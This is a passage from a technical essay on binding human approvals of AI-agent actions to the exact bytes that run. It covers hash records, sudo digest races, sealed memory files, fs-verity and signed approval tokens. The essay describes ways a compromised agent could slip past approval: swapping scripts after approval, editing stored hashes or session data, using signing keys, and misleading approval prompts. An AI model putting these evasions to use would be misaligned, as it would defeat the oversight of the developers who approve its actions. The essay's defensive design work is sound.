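If a record stored the command as one line of text, it would lose the boundaries between the arguments. The line `rm old files` could mean `rm` with two arguments, which deletes two files called `old` and `files`, or `rm` with one argument, which deletes a single file called `old files`. Both commands would have the same text and so the same hash. Kodathala and colleagues guard against a related problem in the data that the approver's device signs. Joining fields end to end can make two different approvals produce identical bytes, so they use a structured format that keeps the fields separate.

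The programs that write and check the record must also format values identically. Microsoft (2026) describes an agent governance toolkit that checks each action at execution time against a plan approved earlier. When Kodathala and colleagues tested the toolkit, it rejected actions that had changed after approval, but three of five sample decimal numbers would have produced a different hash in a checker written in another programming language. This mismatch is inconvenient but safe, because it can only cause the checker to refuse approved actions.

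The approver needs to see the whole argument list. In OpenClaw 2026.2.23, Kumar got a command approved through a prompt that showed only a shell fragment made of placeholders. The prompt left out later items in the list, which filled in the placeholders with the real command. All three attempts succeeded. The next release, 2026.2.24, checked the complete list and rejected all three.

The hash has to come from the execution host because the shell will open the file there. The developer's laptop may have a different copy of `deploy.sh`, perhaps from another branch or with different line endings. A hash of that copy would make the host refuse legitimate runs. If the laptop also made the final comparison, it would find its own copy unchanged while the host ran something else. Symbolic links in the path also have to be resolved on the host, because their targets depend on its file system. The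 gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built resolves links only when the commands execute on the gateway's own machine. OpenClaw also enforces its approvals on the execution host. A hash supplied by the agent can't be trusted, because a compromised agent could hash a harmless copy.

The record must be stored where the agent cannot write. Otherwise, the agent could change `deploy.sh` and replace the stored hash with the new one. A hidden file in the developer's home folder is not good enough, because an agent that runs under the developer's account can usually write anywhere in that folder. Kodathala and colleagues found this weakness in Google's agent framework. It resisted all five mismatched confirmations that they sent through its normal interface, but anyone able to write to its session database could still substitute arguments. LangGraph, another framework, reads the arguments from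 the saved conversation when it resumes, so anyone who can edit that conversation can change what runs.

Kodathala and colleagues propose keeping the record on a separate machine. The agent receives only an identifier for its request, and the gateway executes the call it has stored, not a version the agent resends. A separate user account on the same machine would be a cheaper alternative, provided that the agent cannot gain that account's permissions. The approver may not need a separate device either. In the experiments, confirming on a phone added no measurable protection over a trusted prompt on the agent's host, though that prompt gives no protection once an attacker controls the host.

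Signing the record makes tampering detectable, but the signing key then needs the same protection. In Wang's prototype, the protocol never gives the key to the agent, but Wang acknowledges a gap in how the pilot stored the key on disk.

### Digest rules in sudo

The Unix tool sudo, which runs a command with another user's permissions, has had a check of this kind since 2013. Administrators write its rules in a file called sudoers, which ordinary users normally cannot change. From version 1.8.7, a rule can include a digest, another word for a hash, from the SHA-2 family, to which SHA-256 belongs. sudo's maintainer, Miller (2013), in *Checksum for executed scripts*, gave an example of such a rule for a script (shortened here):

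```
someuser ALL = sha224:118187da...c41a25 /home/oracle/root.sh
```

With this rule, the user can run `root.sh` only while its contents have that hash. According to the sudoers manual published by Arch Linux, a rule can also list several hashes, so an administrator could accept both the old and the new version during an update. Unlike the approval record above, the rule covers later runs as well as the first. It protects `root.sh` because the script itself is the command. In `sh ./deploy.sh`, the command is the shell, so a hash in the rule would cover the shell program but not the script.

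The sudo manual originally suggested digests for cases where the user can write to the command or its folder, which is where the check was weakest. Milburn (2015), in *race condition checking digests/checksums in sudoers*, pointed out that sudo verified the digest while matching rules and started the program later, in a separate operation. The password prompt came between the two, so a user could replace the file while sudo waited for the password, without the split-second timing that the older Unix attacks needed. Miller's *Sudo with PEP (Privilege Extension Prevention)* (2013) had already mentioned a race in folders that unprivileged users can write to. The flaw received a public identifier, recorded in Red Hat's *CVE-2015-8239*, and in 2016 a CentOS patch removed the suggestion from the manual.

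The current sudo manual includes a warning that a user with write access to the command may be able to replace it between the check and the run. When a command has a digest, newer versions of sudo by default run it through an open file handle. This prevents a user from substituting a different file under the same name, but not from writing new text into the original file.

An approval system would have the same flaw as sudo if it compared the hash when a run joined the queue and then waited for an earlier job to finish. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) recommends checking the hash immediately before the action takes effect, along with the current policy, the approver's authority and whether the approval is still unused.

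### Refusing or asking again

When the hashes differ, the host can refuse the run and leave the agent or developer to submit a new request, or it can prompt the approver again immediately. In *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design for agents that use a web browser, the software cancels the action and shows the approval card again if the recipient or amount in the outgoing request differs from the approved one. Kumar accepts either response. Both prevent the changed script from running on the old approval, so the choice depends mostly on whether someone is available to look at the change.

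If a colleague has corrected a typo and the developer is at their desk, a new prompt is quicker. It can show that `web1` became `web2` on one line, which is easier to judge than rereading the full script. To show this, the system must keep the approved bytes as well as the hash, because nobody can tell what changed from two hashes. The prompt should still offer the full script, because a changed line can alter what the unchanged lines do. For example, a new value for a variable affects every later command that uses it.

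Refusal suits a job that runs overnight, when nobody would answer a second prompt. UT Austin's slides propose that a blocked run return a "decision packet" containing the reason, the observed state and a new request, prepared but not executed. They also warn against treating an operator's unavailability as permission. Refusal gives an attacker fewer chances to wear the approver down with prompts, although a compromised agent can usually still submit new requests.

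Whichever response the system uses, it is safer to cancel the old approval after a mismatch. If the approval stays valid, an attacker trying to change the file just after the final comparison could keep retrying until one attempt succeeds, even though the record still matches only the approved bytes. Cancelling the approval lets anyone who can edit the script block the deployment, but they could already do that by deleting the file.

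*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also describes canceling approvals when circumstances change. If someone approves an invoice payment and the company then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorizes the payment, even though the invoice hasn't changed. A similar rule for a deploy script might cancel the approval if someone has since deployed a newer version of the site.

### Objections to exact binding

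A matching hash can prove that a script hasn't changed since it was approved, but not that it is safe. If the developer overlooked a harmful line when approving the script at 10:00, the hash check at 10:05 will still pass. *ZeroGate* (2026) describes similar limits in its own design. Equal hashes do not identify who issued an approval, and a valid signature does not prove that the issuer's decision was sound. Supporters of exact binding can accept these limits, because they claim only that the approver's decision, good or bad, should apply to the code it was about.

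A matching hash doesn't show that a script is safe to run alongside others. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes actions that are acceptable individually but together do something the user has forbidden. For example, one approved script might export customer records to a folder and another might publish that folder, even though both scripts match their stored hashes.

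Wang's prototype bound each approval to the tool, its arguments, the agent and the session, among other fields. In a replay of earlier runs, this stopped every case in which one agent used another's approval. But the binding changed the outcome in only one of 20 runs with the git hook that added extra files to a commit, because the command itself still matched. A hash of `deploy.sh` has the same limit, since it does not cover the other programs that the script starts.

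The approver may also not have read the script. Checking the hash at 10:05 doesn't make that approval any better considered, but it is still useful. If the agent wrote a harmless script and the developer approved it unread, the check prevents a harmful replacement from running, and the record later identifies exactly which bytes the developer accepted.

A better approval prompt may prevent more careless approvals than binding does. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models on a wider set of attacks than the blind copy. The models caught 30% of the attacks when they saw the agent's own description and 98% when trusted software built the prompt. With the prompt from trusted software, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. These figures probably overstate how well a reviewer would do with a long script,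 because a call's recipient and amount fit on a card, while a deploy script may run to hundreds of lines.

Checking the file again by name leaves a short gap before the shell opens it. This gap matters little for accidental edits, but an attacker may still be able to exploit it. The host can close it only by having the shell read the bytes just checked, instead of opening the file again by name.

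## Running the same bytes that were approved

Checking the hash of `deploy.sh` just before the run leaves a short gap, because the shell then opens the file again by name. If another process replaces the file in that gap, the shell runs the replacement even though the log shows a successful check.

In *Writing a self-update bash script* (2026), totomz traced bash, a widely used shell, as it ran a tiny script. Before opening the script, bash made about 150 system calls to load itself and also read some 350 KB of language settings. According to the Linux man page *fexecve(3)*, it "would not suffice" to open a file, compute its checksum and then run it by name.

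On the stricter view of binding, the host should therefore check something that can no longer change, and then run that same thing.

### A private copy

The simplest way to run the same bytes that were approved is to copy the script to a place where the agent cannot write, then check and run only the copy. *memfd_create(2)*, in the Linux man-pages, describes copying data before checking it as the typical way to deal with this kind of race in memory that two programs share. If the host checks the original before copying it, the script can change between the two steps.

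In the deploy example, the approval software could run on the host under its own account, `approvald`:

1. When the request arrives, the host reads `/home/dev/site/deploy.sh` once and writes the bytes to `/var/lib/approvals/f3a8/deploy.sh`. The agent's account can read this copy but cannot change it or any folder above it.
2. The host hashes the copy and shows its text to the developer, who approves at 10:00.
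3. At 10:04 something changes `web1` to `web2` in the original file.
4. At 10:05 the host runs `sh /var/lib/approvals/f3a8/deploy.sh` under the developer's account, in the directory `/home/dev/site`.

The site goes to `web1`, as the developer approved. The shell still opens the script by name, but only `approvald` and root can change what that name refers to. The design works on any operating system with separate accounts and file permissions, and it uses a few kilobytes of disk space per request for a single script.

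A host that only checked the hash would have refused to run the script at 10:05, while one with a private copy ignores the edit and runs the approved text. The private copy is better if the edit was an attack, because the deployment goes ahead safely. But if the edit was a colleague's correction to the server's address, the host deploys to the wrong server with a valid approval. A host using private copies therefore still has a reason to compare the original with the copy and tell the developer about any difference.

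### Relative paths and helper files

Some scripts depend on where they are stored. Suppose `deploy.sh` keeps the server's name in a helper file beside it:

```
#!/bin/sh
here=$(dirname "$0")
. "$here/settings.sh"
rsync -a "$here/build/" "$HOST:/srv/www/"
```

`$0` is the path the shell used to open the script, and `dirname` reduces it to the folder. The third line loads `settings.sh`, which sets `HOST`, and the last line copies the site. When the developer runs the script from its own folder, `here` is that folder. In the private copy, `here` is `/var/lib/approvals/f3a8`, which contains neither `settings.sh` nor the site, so the run stops at the third line.

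If the script had loaded `./settings.sh` instead, it would have worked, because the host kept the original working directory. But it would have loaded the live helper file, which something could have rewritten at 10:04. That is worse than a failure because nobody gets a warning.

The host can preserve `$0` by passing the shell the script's text instead of a file. The shell's `-c` option takes the text as one argument and sets `$0` to the next. Linux limits a single argument to 128 KiB, which is enough for most scripts. However, other users of the machine may be able to read the text in the list of running processes, and helper files remain unprotected.

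To protect the other files in the script's folder too, the host can copy the whole folder when the request arrives and run the script from the copy. This may mean copying gigabytes of build output, and any files the script writes to its own folder end up in the copy instead of the original. The developer also has more to review.

### Running a file through its open handle

The host can avoid a copy by opening the script once and using the same file handle for both the check and the run. The standard function for this is `fexecve`, which starts a program from a handle instead of a path. According to the Linux man-pages, it is meant to let a program verify a file's checksum before executing it. On current Linux systems, it uses the `execveat` system call.

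For a compiled program, this guarantees that the file the host checked is the file that runs. Scripts are harder because the interpreter has to open them again. According to Arch Linux's *execveat(2)*, the kernel gives the interpreter a name such as `/dev/fd/4`, where 4 is the handle's number. On Linux, this name refers to the file that is already open, even if someone has since put another file at the old path.

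The handle has to stay open while the interpreter starts. Programmers normally mark handles to close automatically when a new program starts, but the call fails for scripts if the handle is marked this way. Without the mark, the script inherits an unneeded handle, and scripts that repeatedly start one another this way can run out of handles.

For `sh ./deploy.sh`, `fexecve` would secure only the shell. The host would also have to open `deploy.sh` and pass the shell the open file's `/dev/fd` path instead of `./deploy.sh`.

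sudo's experience gives an idea of the practical costs. When Milburn reported the race in sudo's digest rules, the report predicted that making them completely safe would be "a can of worms (at best)". Miller (2017), in *sudo changeset 10817:6a7623aa9a64*, added a setting, `fdexec`, that controls whether sudo runs commands by path or by handle. Administrators can choose `always`, `never` or the default, `digest_only`. The manual that Arch Linux publishes lists some exceptions. The setting has no effect on systems without `fexecve`, or when a rule allows every command through the built-in name `ALL`.

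Handles then caused problems in ordinary scripts. The Red Hat customer report *The "dirname $0" command in a script is giving a strange output* compares two identical scripts that print the folder they are in. The one without a digest in its sudo rule printed `/scripts`, but the one with a digest printed `/dev/fd`. With a digest, the `deploy.sh` above would therefore have looked for its settings in `/dev/fd`. Red Hat closed the report as "Not a Bug". In another report to Red Hat, adding a digest made sudo run a Korn shell script in bash. A later release fixed this.

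Scripts with digests failed on FreeBSD systems that had not mounted `/dev/fd`. FreeBSD's *Add a patch to fix cryptographic digest in command specification for shell* (2018) checks whether the handle's name exists before trying `fexecve`, and otherwise works around the problem. The workaround is probably to run the script by path, which would leave the race in place on those systems.

### Edits to a running script

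An open handle determines which file the shell reads, but the file's contents can still change. The Linux man-pages say that `fexecve` does not help if someone changes the contents after the checksum, and recommend using file permissions to prevent such changes.

Bash makes the problem worse because it may not read the whole script at the start. Before it starts a child process to run a command, it can go back to the point in the file just after that command, and it later continues reading from the file. Ramey (2018), who maintains bash, says in *History of bash's support for self-modifying shell scripts?* that he wrote this behaviour in 1992 as a precaution, so that parent and child processes would have a consistent view of the script, and not to support scripts that change themselves.

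An edit at 10:07 can therefore affect a deployment that began at 10:05. If the deployment takes 20 minutes, the script may stay vulnerable for most of that time. A hash check run before the deployment starts will not detect such an edit.

*Potential Bash Script Vulnerability* (Millar, 2024) demonstrates the flaw using a script that waits ten seconds and then reaches a line that does nothing. If someone replaces that line during the wait using the editor nano, bash runs the new command. If they use vim, which saves a new file under the old name, bash runs the original line.

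A script's author can reduce the risk by putting all the commands between braces, because bash must read the whole block before running any of it. totomz says that later changes to the file then have no effect. Millar's version also ends the block with `exit`. Without that line, bash continues reading after the closing brace and runs anything appended there. totomz also suggests using `cat` to read the file and pipe it to bash. This works for scripts of ordinary size, but a very long script does not fit in the pipe at once, so `cat` has to read the rest later.

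An approval system can't rely on braces, because the agent often writes the script and could leave them out. Millar notes that some other scripting languages read the whole script before running any of it, but shells typically do not.

Millar also doubts that this behaviour is an exploit in its own right, since it requires a process that already has permission to change the script. This argument is good when someone runs their own script with their own permissions, but weaker for approvals, because an agent may be allowed to edit `deploy.sh` and still need approval to run it. If the agent edits the script during an approved run, it can run code that nobody approved.

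### Sealed memory files

On Linux, the `memfd_create` system call creates a file that exists only in memory, which the host can then seal against changes. The host copies the script into this file and adds seals that prevent any process from writing to the file, lengthening it, shortening it or changing its seals. It then hashes the sealed contents, compares the result with the approval record, and gives the shell the file's `/dev/fd` path. Because the host seals the file before hashing it, the shell will read the same bytes the host checked, even if bash is still reading 20 minutes later.

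Container software already uses this method. In 2019 developers found a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers, that let a privileged container overwrite runc on the host machine. Ubuntu describes a fix in which runc copies itself into a sealed memory file and runs the copy. According to the documentation for runc's *exeseal* package, runc can guarantee that a copy is safe only if it is in a sealed memory file, because runc cannot completely verify other kinds of copy.

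The copy takes up memory. According to runc documentation hosted by Google, the copy usually exists for only a few hundred milliseconds. A shell script may need its copy for the whole run, but a few kilobytes hardly matter. The more noticeable drawback is that `$0` changes, as it does with sudo.

The Linux man-pages say that sealing is normally unnecessary between a parent process and its child, since both run under the same user account and trust each other. That assumption is unsafe for an agent that may be following instructions from a malicious web page. The agent needs a separate account even if the script is sealed, because an agent that shares an account with the approval software may also be able to interfere with that software directly, for instance by attaching a debugger.

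### fs-verity

Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* describes a feature that can give similar protection to a script that has to stay on disk. The file system divides the file into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. It then groups the hashes into blocks and hashes those, repeating until one hash is left at the top of what is called a Merkle tree. Changing any byte of the file changes this final hash. With SHA-256, 128 hashes fit in a 4,096-byte block, so a script of up to 512 KiB needs at most one level of hashes below the final one.

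Once someone turns on fs-verity for a file, nobody can write to it, even with permissions that would normally allow it. The kernel also checks the file's data against its hash tree whenever it loads that data from disk. If a faulty or malicious disk returns different data, the read fails. With an ordinary hash, the host checks the script once and doesn't check later reads.

fs-verity protects the file but not its name, so users can still rename or delete the file and put another in its place. The host therefore has to open the script, get the fs-verity digest of the open file, compare it with the digest in the approval record, and run the script through the same handle. The kernel returns this digest equally fast for a file of any size. Because it differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash, the approval record has to contain the fs-verity digest.

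According to the Linux kernel documentation, fs-verity is mainly for files such as executables that a package manager installs. It is less suited to a script that an agent rewrites several times an hour. Editors that write into the existing file can't change a protected script, and copies of the script aren't protected.

### Kernel checks on scripts

Linux can also check files across the whole system. Its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) has an appraisal function that, according to the IMA documentation, checks a file's integrity using a hash or signature stored with it. If the stored value does not match and the policy enforces appraisal, the kernel denies access. The usual starting policy covers all files that root owns, according to the documentation's *IMA Policy* page. It would leave out a `deploy.sh` owned by the developer, although an administrator can add rules, including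 one that prevents changes to a signed file.

The kernel can apply its rules for executed files to the script when the command is `./deploy.sh`, but only to the shell when the command is `sh ./deploy.sh`.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes AT_EXECVE_CHECK, an `execveat` flag meant to remove this difference. An interpreter opens a script and calls `execveat` with the flag, and the kernel checks whether it would allow the file to run, without running it. The documentation advises interpreters to pass a file descriptor, because checking by path would allow another race. Zohar (2024), in *ima*, connected the flag to IMA, so the result can depend on a script's stored hash or signature.

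The kernel does not enforce the result of the check. According to the documentation, interpreters should by default make the check and ignore the result. An administrator can use one setting to tell interpreters to obey it and another to tell them to reject commands typed or passed as text. Without the second setting, anyone whose script failed the check could pass the same text to `sh -c`. Interpreters also need new code to make the check. *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*, an earlier version of the proposal, lists the C library as the first thing to patch and script interpreters as the second.

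IMA and the flag both apply the system's policy, which doesn't include what the developer approved at 10:00. If last month's `deploy.sh` has a valid signature, it passes appraisal even though the developer approved this month's version. An approval system would still need to compare the script about to run with the one that was approved.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | Where it works |
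|---|---|---|---|
| Private copy | The shell reads the approved text | Scripts may not find files stored beside them | Any system with separate accounts |
| Open handle | The shell reads the file that the host checked, but its text may change | `$0` changes | Systems with `fexecve`; `execveat` needs Linux 3.19 or later |
| Sealed memory file | The shell reads the approved text | `$0` changes, and the copy uses memory | Linux 3.17 or later |
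| fs-verity | The text of a particular file on disk cannot change | Nobody can edit the file in place | Linux, on the ext4, f2fs and btrfs file systems |
| IMA appraisal | A file covered by the policy matches its stored hash or signature | Someone has to write the policy and maintain the stored values | Linux with IMA turned on |
| AT_EXECVE_CHECK | The interpreter can find out whether the system's policy allows a script | Interpreters need changes and must obey the answer | Recent Linux kernels with adapted interpreters |

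### References by content

Approvals often refer to things that are not yet on the host, such as a version of a repository or a container image. The host can still ensure that it runs the approved bytes if the reference is computed from the content.

A Git commit hash, unlike a branch name, always refers to the same version, because Git computes it from a snapshot of all the files it tracks. If the developer approves a commit hash, the host can fetch that commit into a folder the agent cannot write to and run `deploy.sh` there. The script then finds the `settings.sh` from the same commit, and nobody has to copy the developer's whole folder. The commit often lacks build output, because teams usually tell Git to ignore it, so the host may have to rebuild the site. The folder has to be protected because the commit hash does not stop anyone from editing the files after Git writes them.

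Git's default hash function, SHA-1, is no longer collision-resistant. Researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. Git now detects that kind of attack, and new repositories can use SHA-256.

Container images can similarly be referenced by tag or by digest. A tag such as `site:latest` refers to whichever image its publisher last gave that name. A digest, as in `site@sha256:9c4e...12`, identifies one exact image, and the software that downloads the image can check it against the digest. With a digest, security fixes no longer arrive automatically, because each new image has a new digest and needs a new approval.

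The host should download a script from a web address only once, show that copy to the approver and run the same copy, because the server could send something different if the host downloaded it again.

### How much the last milliseconds matter

A team that already checks the hash just before the run may reasonably ask whether the remaining race is worth any of this trouble. Suppose 10 milliseconds pass between the check and the moment the shell opens the file, and colleagues make ten innocent edits to `deploy.sh` at random times in an eight-hour day. The chance that one of them falls in a particular gap is about 1 in 288,000. With 20 deployments a day, this would happen roughly once in 58 years. (Edits during a run are more likely, because a run lasts longer.)

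An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 50% at 69 attempts. Single-use approvals slow the attacker down because each attempt needs a new approval. If the attacker changes the file too early, the host finds a mismatch and cancels the approval, and if they change it too late, the approved script has already started. But at 20 deployments a day, 69 attempts take less than four days. Changes made too early leave refusals in the log, which a team might investigate or blame on a colleague's edits.

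The attacker may also be able to raise the 1%. Borisov and colleagues did this against Dean and Hu's defence by slowing the victim program, and an agent with access to the host can do the same by keeping the disk busy. The 10-millisecond figure is for a machine that nobody is trying to slow down.

If a script does not depend on other files, making a private copy is so easy that nobody needs to estimate these odds. The objection is more persuasive when a copy would break a working script and the team is worried only about accidents. If attacks are a concern, a script that loads `settings.sh` has a bigger weakness than the last milliseconds, because an attacker can rewrite that file at any time in the five minutes after the approval and the hash of `deploy.sh` will still match.

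## Signing scripts and signing approvals

Stored hashes and private copies work only on a host that has a trustworthy record of what the developer approved. With signatures, a host can instead check a script or an approval using a public key, which can be the same on every machine. A publisher or reviewer can sign the script, and hosts then run any script with a valid signature from someone they trust. Alternatively, the approver can sign the approval, and the signature then applies to one planned run.

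### Signed scripts in PowerShell

To sign a script, software hashes it and uses the signer's private key to compute a signature from the hash. It attaches the signature to the script, usually with a certificate, a file in which a certification authority confirms who owns the matching public key. Before the run, the host takes these steps:

1. Separate the signature from the script and hash the script.
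2. Use the public key to check that the signature matches the hash.
3. Check that a certification authority the host trusts issued the certificate, and that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.
4. Check that the signer is on the host's list of trusted publishers.
5. Run the script only if every check succeeds.

If something changes `web1` to `web2` at 10:04, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. Whatever made the edit cannot sign the new text without the private key.

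PowerShell, Microsoft's shell and scripting language, has these checks built in. According to Microsoft's *about_Signing*, it keeps the signature in a comment block at the end of the script. An execution policy determines which scripts need one. The AllSigned policy requires a trusted publisher's signature on every script, including those the user wrote on the same computer. A looser policy, RemoteSigned, requires signatures only on downloaded scripts, so a script an agent has just written would run without one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Securing PowerShell in the Enterprise* (2021) recommends running only signed scripts as the first step beyond PowerShell's default setup, along with a list of approved scripts and protection for the signing certificates.

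Microsoft's documentation says that PowerShell's execution policy "isn't a security system that restricts user actions", because a user whose script fails the check can type its contents at the command line. PowerShell enforces these policies only on Windows. In Microsoft's *PowerShell’s Security Guiding Principles* (2008), the developer Lee Holmes compares the policies to seatbelts, which people can always take off. AllSigned helps users avoid running an attacker's script by mistake, but it does not protect against malware already running on the machine, because any program a user starts can do whatever the user can.

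Like that malware, an agent running under the developer's account can pass the text of an unsigned script straight to PowerShell. If an administrator sets AllSigned through Group Policy, the central settings for an organization's Windows computers, the agent cannot override it with a command-line option, but it can still pass the text. AllSigned therefore restricts an agent only if something else controls how the agent starts PowerShell. Microsoft's *Review Windows PowerShell and AppLocker* recommends App Control for Business, which restricts which applications and scripts Windows will run. Microsoft treats App Control as a security feature whose flaws it commits to fixing, but lists the execution policy only as an extra layer of defence.

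### One review for many machines

Signed scripts are most useful to a team with many machines. If a team deploys to 200 servers using stored hashes, every server needs its own protected record or a connection to a central one, and someone has to update the records for each new version of the script. With signatures, an administrator installs the public key on each server once. A reviewer then reads and signs each new version, and any server can verify it, even without a network connection. The team can send the script by email or post it on a public download site, because tampering would invalidate the signature.

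The review may also be better, because a team can justify spending an hour on a script that will run in 200 places. A developer who has to answer 200 separate prompts will probably stop reading them after the first few.

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would bring these advantages to agent skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a skill as a folder containing an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and optionally scripts, templates and data. If the author signed only the scripts, an attacker could still rewrite the instructions that tell the agent how to use them. So the signature has to cover the whole folder, for example through a signed list of every file and its hash.

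*InterSAGE* (2026) describes a protocol for agents that work with one another, in which software verifies the distributor's signature when an agent installs a skill. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), a signed skill also comes with the results of automated analyses of its code. A signed statement links the hashes of those results to a verification level, which the agent's software checks again at start-up. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) leaves a public signing service for skills, with a log of every release, to future work.

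If the software checks a skill only at installation or start-up, the skill can change before the agent uses it. This matters more when the check also decides how often the agent needs approval. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a skill gets its verification level at start-up and keeps it for the whole session. Unverified skills need a person's approval for every irreversible call, but verified ones need it only for capabilities outside their verified list. If someone rewrites a verified skill's script during the session and the agent then reads the new version from disk, the unreviewed code runs with fewer prompts. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of Model Context Protocol security, recommends verifying signatures both when loading a tool and when calling it.

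#### Signed tool definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose signatures for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. The provider signs the tool's definition, which contains the tool's name, description, inputs and outputs, version number and permissions. The agent's software verifies the signature, asks the user to approve the tool, and stores the version number and the definition's hash. It asks for approval again if the version number rises, or if the hash changes while the version number stays the same.

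However, the provider signs a description of the tool, while the code runs on the provider's server. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of an approved wallpaper tool that later starts searching the user's documents for financial keywords. They suggest including a hash of the server's interface specification, so that changing the interface requires a new version and new approval. But a provider can change what the server does with a request without changing the interface or invalidating the signature. A signed script is easier to protect, because the signature covers the same text that the shell reads.

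The pseudocode that Bhatt and colleagues published can also approve an older version of a definition without asking the user. If a provider presents a definition older than the approved one, the software logs a warning, and a comment leaves the choice to allow, warn or block to local policy. Unless somebody adds a rule to block it, the procedure continues and stores the older version as approved.

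### The wrong script with a valid signature

A script's signature does not show that anyone approved the script for the current task. Suppose the team has also signed `reset.sh`, which empties the test database before a monthly trial. At 10:04 a compromised agent overwrites `deploy.sh` with it. The host finds a valid signature from a trusted colleague and runs the file, because the signature covers the text but not the file's name. The signature does not cover the arguments either, so if a signed script takes the server's name as an argument, the agent can run it on the live server without changing the script.

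When a user runs a downloaded script from a new publisher, PowerShell's options include "Run once" and "Always run". If the user chooses "Always run", PowerShell stops asking about that publisher, so the user has accepted everything the publisher has signed or will sign.

A related problem is that old versions of a script stay validly signed. Suppose the March version of `deploy.sh` copied customer records into a public folder by mistake, and the team corrected it in April. An attacker only has to put the March version back. According to about_Signing, most signing certificates last a year, but a timestamp from a trusted server can keep a signature valid for many years after that. The timestamp saves the team from signing all its scripts again every year, but it also keeps the signatures on flawed versions valid.

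The team could revoke the certificate, but this could also stop good scripts signed with the same key. It could instead send every server a list of withdrawn hashes, but the servers would then need regular updates, which signatures were supposed to avoid, and one that had been offline for a week would still run the March version. The team could also include the script's name and a version number in the signed text and have each server refuse any version older than the newest it has run. This needs only a local record, but a newly installed server has no history to compare with, and the team would have to sign an earlier version again under a new number to return to it in an emergency.

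Even the current version may be harmful if the reviewer missed something. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* therefore treats signed skills as untrusted code. It compares trusting them to assuming a program is free of malware because the operating system's vendor signed it.

### Signing the approval of one run

Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a payment code to be valid only for one amount and payee, a rule known as dynamic linking. It also requires the bank to show the payer both values and to protect what it displays until the payer has used the code. Under Article 4, the bank may accept each code only once, and nobody must be able to forge a code or work out a new one from an old one.

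The rule does not require the customer to sign anything. The European Banking Authority explains that the regulation leaves the technical solution open and that the code does not have to come from the payer's device. The bank can therefore generate and check the code itself.

Under the article's rule for batches, one code can approve several payments if it is specific to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, this lets a code for paying €900 to Anna and €100 to Ben also approve paying €100 to Anna and €900 to Ben, because the total and the payees are the same. A hash of the complete list would detect the difference. An approval of a script should similarly cover the whole plan, because a summary such as "copy the site to the test server" could describe many different scripts.

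A signed approval, or token, for the deploy example could look like this:

```
plan_hash = sha256(argv, program, directory, env_hash,
                   script, script_hash)
body      = (plan_hash, approver, host, one_use_id, expires_at)
token     = (body, sign(approver_private_key, body))
```

The plan has the same fields as in the stored approval record, and the host recomputes its hash just before the run. It then verifies the signature with the approver's public key and checks the other fields. Leaving out any field would allow a different attack:

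| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the plan | The agent gets a harmless script approved and uses the token to run another |
| Approver | A trainee with a valid key approves a deployment that only a senior developer may approve |
| Execution host | The agent takes an approval for the test machine to a live machine with the same folders |
| One-use number | The agent runs the deployment a second time with the same token |
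| Expiry time | The agent keeps an unused token until next month, when another team is using the test server |

All five fields have to be inside the signed part. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) makes this point about the one-use number. If the number were only attached to the token, an attacker could replace it with a new one and reuse an old approval.

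Using a token does not change its signature, so the host must record the numbers it has already accepted. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an earlier design by Kodathala for signed messages from users to agents, keeps these numbers in a shared store that can record each one only once, and by default accepts messages only within a 300-second window. If a token names one execution host, that host can keep the list locally and delete each number once its token expires, which is after 15 minutes in UT Austin's example. A token that was valid on all 200 servers would need a shared list, so a team would lose much of the independence that makes signed scripts attractive.

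Some designs allow more reuse. *HDP* (2026) describes signed tokens that record which person delegated a task to an agent. To limit replay, each token expires, after 24 hours by default, and is tied to one session. Someone who steals a token can still reuse it within that session until it expires. *HDP* recommends lifetimes of minutes for systems that need more security, but someone can use even a short-lived token to start a deployment twice if the host doesn't record its use.

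A token also protects only what its fields cover. Wang's prototype, for example, has no field for a script's contents, so its token would stay valid if `deploy.sh` changed at 10:04.

### Where the keys are

A signature gives no protection against an agent that can use the signing key. Microsoft warns in about_Signing that malicious programs may be able to sign scripts with a private key stored on the user's computer. Microsoft's sample script signs any file it is given with the first signing certificate in the user's certificate store. An agent with access to the developer's account could sign a script it has just changed in the same way. Microsoft recommends turning on strong protection for the private key to prevent automated signing.

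Kodathala and colleagues keep the key on the approver's phone as a passkey, which signs only after the user confirms on the device. They used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to show that this design binds each run to its approval under certain assumptions. When they dropped an assumption, Tamarin found an attack. For example, an agent that registers its own key before the user registers a phone can approve its own requests. The gateway therefore requires a one-time code, sent through a channel the agent cannot access, to register a user's first passkey.

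A signed approval also depends on the web page showing the developer the right script, because a passkey signs a value without displaying what it stands for. A dishonest page could show one script and get a signature for another, and that signature would still verify correctly.

The host's list of trusted public keys also needs protection. An agent that can add its own public key to the list can sign its own approvals, just as one that can edit a stored hash can approve its own changes. Signatures reduce the data each host must protect but do not eliminate it.

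A file can still change after its signature is verified. If the host verifies `deploy.sh` and the shell then opens it by name, the shell may run different contents from those the host verified. To prevent this, the host needs a private or sealed copy, as it would with a plain hash. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* acknowledges this limit in its own design: "Authorization binding is not equivalent to execution binding."

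### When a stored hash is enough

If the same machine records the approval, checks it and runs the script, a plain hash in a protected record is normally enough. UT Austin's record, for example, has no signature. If the approval software signed this record with a key kept on the same machine, an attacker who could rewrite the record could probably use the key too.

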